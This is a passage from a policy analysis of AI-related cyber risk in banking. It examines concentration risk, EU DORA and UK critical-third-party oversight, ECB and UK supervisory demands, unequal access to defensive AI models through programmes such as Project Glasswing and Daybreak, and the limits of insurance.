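If every bank relies on the same defence, a fault in it can harm them all, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. Kopp and colleagues found that relatively few companies dominated cybersecurity services, and that newcomers struggled to compete even when they had better technology. Government backing for one shared AI defence could make this concentration worse.

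Suppose twenty banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a breach in any month. A shared tool halves that chance, but has a 0.1 per cent chance each month of failing and shutting down all twenty. With the tool, the expected number of banks hit each month falls from 0.2 to 0.12, but the chance of all twenty being hit at once rises from almost nothing to 0.1 per cent a month, or about once in 83 years. A supervisor worried about systemic risk might reasonably reject the tool.

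Banks can avoid some of this danger by sharing warnings and fixes without all running the same product. Kashyap and Wetherilt want regulators to encourage more varied choices of software. They do not see how to set a tax on popular products, the textbook remedy, so they suggest stress tests instead. A regulator could assume that the most widely used product has failed, and require banks without an alternative to prepare one. Suppliers of less popular products would benefit from such a test, even if their products were poor.

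### Protected incumbents and careless firms

Public status could also help the companies that are already largest. ARI wants the government to identify the most important AI companies, give them priority for public resources, and help with finance and faster building permits. Banks might then treat the official list as a guide to safe suppliers, which would increase the concentration that ARI worries about. Smaller rivals of the listed companies have the most reason to object.

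Government protection might also lead firms to invest less in their own security. Kunreuther and Heal cite the economists Orszag and Stiglitz, whose work on fire protection suggests that people invest less in their own safety when the government spends more on it. A bank that expects state experts to rescue it may similarly put off testing its backups.

How serious this is depends on what infrastructure status involves. In the two-firm game, a subsidy of just over 1 leaves the firm paying almost 8 of the 9 itself. The status could also add duties, such as the incident reporting that ARI wants for AI companies. Kashyap and Wetherilt would keep the responsibility with firms by making them assume that an attack will succeed and plan for a long disruption.

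Unlike rules that name a product, rules that specify a result, such as restoring payments by the end of the day, also leave room for new suppliers. Rosenzweig similarly preferred flexible standards to mandatory ones imposed from above. Rosenzweig testified in a personal capacity but had private clients, and companies generally prefer flexible rules.

### General resilience or specialised AI tools

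A working backup helps a bank recover from a criminal attack, a faulty update or a flood, while a tool for detecting AI-assisted attacks can help only with the first. Suppose a bank has a 4 per cent chance each year of a serious outage from an AI-assisted attack and a 12 per cent chance of one from any other cause, and each outage costs £50 million. A tool that halves the number of successful AI-assisted attacks would save an average of £1 million a year, compared with £4 million for better backups that halve the cost of every outage. These numbers are invented, but the ECB's finding that malicious actions caused only a small share of major incidents at euro area banks suggests that other causes matter more for now.

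Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that engineers made the underlying mistake before AI, when they connected power grids, hospitals and financial networks for efficiency and put off dealing with the security risks. Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, which researches how to protect such systems for the US government and would benefit from more spending on them. Adrian and colleagues stress containment and recovery because banks can no longer rely on prevention alone.

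However, backups cannot make stolen secrets secret again, and a bank that restores software with the same flaw may let the attacker straight back in. Someone still has to find and fix the flaw, and people working by hand may be too slow when attackers use AI. Adrian and colleagues therefore recommend automated defences as well. But a small bank that has never tested its backups would probably do better to pay for that test first. It can more easily leave the search for flaws in shared software to others, because one well-funded team can do it for every bank at once.

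## Evidence from law, access, insurance and spending

Governments have started to supervise some of the technology companies that banks rely on, much as they supervise payment systems. As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor Britain had brought a specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, under that supervision. Officials have pressed banks to defend themselves better against AI-assisted attacks, mostly by repeating existing rules. Access to the best defensive models has depended on two companies and on US export policy.

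### How a technology supplier becomes critical

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three European authorities that supervise banks, insurers and securities markets can designate technology suppliers as critical. They review firms' registers of technology contracts, assess how critical each supplier is, and give those they select a chance to object, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria: how much a large failure at the supplier would harm the financial system, how important its customers are, how heavily each part of finance relies on it, and how easily customers could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud,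 Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group among them.

These companies must pay annual fees and let the authorities examine how they handle security, incidents and subcontractors. If the authorities find a weakness, they recommend a remedy, and a company that does not comply must explain why. The authorities can then publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

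The authorities would find that last power hardest to use against the suppliers that matter most. If 200 banks ran their payment software on one cloud and had no alternative, ordering them to stop using it would cause the outage the authorities feared. The threat is more credible against a supplier that banks can easily replace, but such a supplier is less likely to be on the list.

In Britain the Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). The process takes about six months (Linklaters, *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*). The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with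 new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The British regulators can make and enforce rules for these nine companies. The companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*). The regime covers only the systemic services that each company provides to finance, so it applies to some of BlackRock's technology but not the whole company.

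Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Morgan Lewis expects some designated companies to argue that official oversight should reassure their customers, and so to offer those customers less control. A bank could then know less about its cloud provider than it did before the designation.

British and EU regulators agreed in January to coordinate their oversight, which is sensible because the largest cloud companies are on both lists. But there is little evidence yet that designation makes a supplier more reliable. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. The EU had designated both companies a year earlier. These outages do not show that the oversight failed, since nobody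 expected it to prevent every outage. It may have shortened these two or prevented others.

### Why the lists contain no specialist AI developer

Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of suppliers under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later". In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

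The simplest explanation for AI developers' absence from the EU's 2025 list is that banks do not yet depend on them for the most critical services. That fits the British survey, in which only about two firms had given AI agents broad autonomy. But the EU's method could miss AI that reaches banks inside other companies' products, and the list predates the models that prompted the official warnings of 2026.

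Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services, so existing oversight may already cover some of the AI banks use. The European authorities have begun asking designated suppliers how they manage risks from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

The four European criteria are based on how many customers a supplier has and what would happen to them if it failed. They are poorly suited to a developer whose failure would mainly hurt people who aren't its customers. Suppose a start-up with no customers in finance trains a model that is very good at hacking, and fails to stop thieves from copying it. The thieves could use the model to attack hundreds of banks, yet the start-up would score close to zero on every criterion. Designating the developers that banks buy from would therefore not secure all the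 models that could be used against banks.

AI companies may want to join out of self-interest. Oversight costs money, but a bank may see a place on the official list as a sign of quality. The British process takes six months, roughly as long as open-weight models have taken to catch up with the best closed ones, so a developer's importance could change while officials are still considering it.

### What supervisors have asked banks to do

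The European Central Bank has made the most concrete demand. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises directly. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that each bank had to assess the new AI-enabled cyber threats without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October, with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* called the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect.

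In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the ECB told euro area finance ministers on 9 November that it was assessing the plans. It had no results to report, but it intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It also postponed its yearly questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September to February 2027, which gave banks' staff more time for the plans but will delay the answers by five months.

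A plan may not be carried out, and the ECB's other recent actions are less forceful than the letter. Its 2026 review found weaknesses at 92 per cent of banks, but only 12 per cent of the new corrective measures it imposed on 78 banks concerned operational risk, compared with 33 per cent for credit risk, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). The number of new measures fell by about half. The 12 per cent figure does not prove that the ECB neglected operational risk, because the ECB deliberately simplified its review to concentrate on the most severe problems, and older measures may still cover many of the weaknesses. The ECB also plans on-site inspections and simulated attacks on banks' systems, which would test more than a written plan can.

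British authorities took a softer approach. In May 2026 the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury told firms to make sure their boards understand frontier AI, to fix more flaws faster, and to recover quickly from disruption. A footnote to *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* says it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The authorities also told firms to control the operational risks of faster patching, which leaves each bank to decide how much testing it can safely skip. According to Reuters, Britain's banking supervisor also urged lenders around the start of December to prepare contingency plans to protect their encryption.

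On 31 July the three European authorities encouraged financial firms to monitor continuously for vulnerabilities and invest enough in resilience. Their statement put no new legal duties on AI suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. DORA affects AI suppliers mainly through their customers, whose contracts must include terms such as rights to audit the supplier and end the agreement. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier may also have to take part in simulated attacks. A large bank can probably insist on these terms, but a small one renting a popular model has less bargaining power.

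| Measure | Addressed to | Legal force | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA's rules for firms | EU financial firms | Binding | In force since January 2025 |
| DORA's oversight of suppliers | Designated suppliers | Binding oversight, but suppliers can decline recommendations if they explain why | 19 companies, no specialist AI developer |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designated suppliers | Binding for systemic services | Nine companies, no specialist AI developer |
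| ECB letter, July | Large euro area banks | Compulsory plan under existing rules | Plans due 31 October, no results by 9 November |
| UK statement, May | British financial firms | Guidance | No new expectations |
| European authorities' statement, July | EU financial firms | Guidance | Questions to designated suppliers under way |

According to Adrian and colleagues, the United States relies on existing banking rules, sector-specific guidance and AI frameworks that are still developing. In a 2025 report, the Federal Reserve named AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and dependence on outside suppliers as emerging challenges. The ECB's letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so these banks had to produce a plan for the ECB before American regulators had asked for a similar one. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) describes the letter as a preview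 of what American regulators "may eventually demand".

Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested in December that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. Regulators could easily check whether banks met a deadline, but a bank with a backlog of patches could meet it only by testing less. A deadline for banks would work better if software makers also had to meet deadlines for writing patches and test them more thoroughly before release.

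### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Soon after, OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity models and a similar programme, Daybreak. The partners in such programmes included technology and security companies, financial institutions and governments, according to the European Systemic Risk Board.

Most of the early access went to US-based institutions. Institutions in a few other countries followed, but at first neither company offered access in the EU. The programmes later admitted some EU institutions, though not from every member state. Then Anthropic withdrew its latest models from all customers, citing US export controls that allowed only US nationals access, and Project Glasswing effectively stopped.

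The Board does not explain why a restriction on foreigners also cut off American customers. One likely reason is that large companies employ people of many nationalities. A bank in New York may have Indian, British and Canadian engineers on its security team, and Anthropic could not easily check each user's nationality.

The suspension took a tool away from defenders but did not stop others from developing similar ones, such as GLM-5.3, which anyone could download from August. OpenAI's Daybreak was a separate programme, and the Board's account does not suggest that it stopped too.

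Access to frontier models was evidently still selective in November. The ECB wrote that large technology suppliers "often have privileged access" to frontier models with strong cyber abilities and know how to use them, according to CNA. It therefore thought that outsourcing to these suppliers could make banks more resilient, but warned that most of them are based outside the EU. A small bank that cannot get the best model may have good reason to move its systems to a large cloud company that can. If many banks do this, unequal access will increase concentration.

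Neither programme resembles how governments usually treat infrastructure. A water company generally has to serve every household in its area, on terms a regulator can check. Under these programmes, two companies picked the customers, and one government could override their choice. The Board compares frontier models with advanced semiconductors and rare earth minerals, which governments ration for strategic reasons. It expects that other countries could permanently classify the models as technology with civilian and military uses.

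### Why unequal access could be a risk in itself

The Board argues that a gap in defences can damage the financial system even before an attack. If investors come to think EU banks are less well defended than American ones, they may demand higher interest to lend to them or take their business elsewhere. A foreign government could also threaten to withdraw access during a dispute. Within the EU, a loss of trust in the institutions with the weakest defences may spread to others.

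Attackers can also respond to a gap in defences by changing targets. Suppose a criminal group attacks ten of a country's twenty banks each month, and each attack has a 5 per cent chance of success. The group averages 0.5 break-ins a month. Ten of the banks then get a defensive model that cuts the chance to 1 per cent. If the group still chooses targets at random, the average falls to 0.3. If it attacks only the ten banks without the model, the average stays at 0.5, so the model protects the banks that have it but doesn't reduce the total number of break-ins.

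Defences for shared software are different because the fixes reach every user. This is the best argument for starting with a few capable partners. But attackers can also learn from the fixes, so a programme like Glasswing could temporarily make banks less safe if they are slow to patch.

If only a few institutions can have a new model at first, there is a strong case for starting with payment systems and the largest banks, since simulations suggest that their failure would do by far the most damage. Starting with small lenders would be fairer but might protect the system less. The Board's concern is more convincing when access depends on nationality than when it depends on an institution's importance. Giving American banks access does little to protect a European settlement system that every euro area bank needs.

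The Board suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use frontier models together, which could spare small banks the cost of their own licences and specialists. But a shared team would hold a valuable list of unfixed flaws, so it would need very good security.

Adrian and colleagues see a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as banks elsewhere, with the same flaws, but they have fewer security staff, less experienced supervisors and less access to advanced defensive tools. They may also take longer to install patches. The IMF staff warn that AI-related cyber risk could help fragment the global financial system. For example, a bank in London might stop dealing with banks in a country whose defences it distrusts, which would make it harder for people there to trade or receive money from abroad.

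Adrian and colleagues' argument is plausible but mostly unmeasured. They give no figures for how many institutions in poorer countries have access to defensive models, or how much later those institutions install patches. Since they wrote, free models such as GLM-5.3 have made access cheaper, but a bank with two security staff still cannot check hundreds of reported flaws. For many of these banks, the IMF's offer of training and practical guidance may be more useful than a licence for the newest model.

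### Insurance and security budgets

Insurers could provide an independent assessment of the risk, because they lose money if they misjudge it. Their prices and exclusions would show whether they expect AI to cause many simultaneous losses. In their May statement, the British authorities told firms to consider whether they had appropriate insurance. They did not say whether insurers covered AI-assisted attacks, or on what terms, so the statement is evidence of official concern but not of a change in the insurance market.

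Insurers handle separate losses much better than simultaneous ones. According to Reuters, the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said hackers had stolen about €100 million from it. An insurer can spread a loss like that across many customers who had no theft that year, but not if all its customers claim at once.

Suppose one insurer covers all twenty banks in the earlier example and pays £10 million for each breach. Each bank has a 1 per cent chance of a breach every month, so the insurer expects to pay £2 million a month and might charge £2.5 million a month in total. If the breaches are independent, the chance of paying £50 million or more in a month is about 1.4 in a million. If half the risk comes from a shared provider, the expected payment is still £2 million, but in about one month in 200 the insurer has to pay at least £200 million, or 80 months of premiums.

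An insurer in that position has good reason to cap its payments or exclude failures at shared providers. Banks would then be covered for breaches they could probably survive anyway, but have little cover for one that threatened the whole system. A public backstop, in which a government promises to pay losses above a set limit, could fill the gap. If it covered AI-assisted attacks and banks had to meet security standards to qualify, it would be strong evidence that the government treated the risk as shared.

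Official statements about spending have the same weakness. Buch said in November that banks must invest enough in the security of their operations, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). The ECB, the British authorities and the three European authorities have all given similar advice, but calls to spend more do not show what banks actually spend. Bank of America's 1,000 contractors are a sign of change at one very rich bank, but they are a poor guide to what other banks are doing.

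The ECB may soon have better evidence, because the action plans had to specify resources. Total spending would be weak evidence that AI security is infrastructure, since any sensible bank might increase its security budget to protect its own customers. Stronger evidence would be banks paying for work that also protects their competitors, such as finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. The European Systemic Risk Board worries that continually rising security costs could make banks less profitable and weaken them over time.

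### Practice against the four tests

Official practice gives a different answer for each of the four tests of infrastructure.

| Test | What institutions and governments do | How far practice has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Many activities depend on it | More than 90 per cent of banks under ECB supervision use AI tools | Use is widespread, but neither list treats a specialist AI developer as critical |
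| It is hard to replace | DORA makes difficulty of replacement a criterion for designation | Changed for cloud companies, not yet for specialist AI developers |
| Its benefits reach people who do not pay | Selected partners fix flaws in software that others also use | Changed in part, but nobody outside the programmes has a right to the tools |
| Its failure spreads | Officials warn of simultaneous attacks, and the ECB will compare banks' plans | Mostly language, since each bank still plans for itself |

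The 90 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of dependence on AI than it looks, because it counts any bank that uses AI to summarise documents, which the bank could stop doing immediately. The summer's suspension was also a poor test of whether banks can do without a frontier model, because it removed only a tool for finding flaws.

Practice has changed most where the case for infrastructure was already strong before 2026. Parliament created the British regime in 2023, and DORA has applied since January 2025, so neither began as a response to Mythos. The ECB's compulsory plans are the clearest new demand made in response to frontier AI, but they are meant to protect banks from attack and do little to protect the AI systems themselves. Requiring developers to guard their models against theft, whether or not they have customers in finance, would protect those systems more directly than anything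 European or British financial supervisors have yet required.
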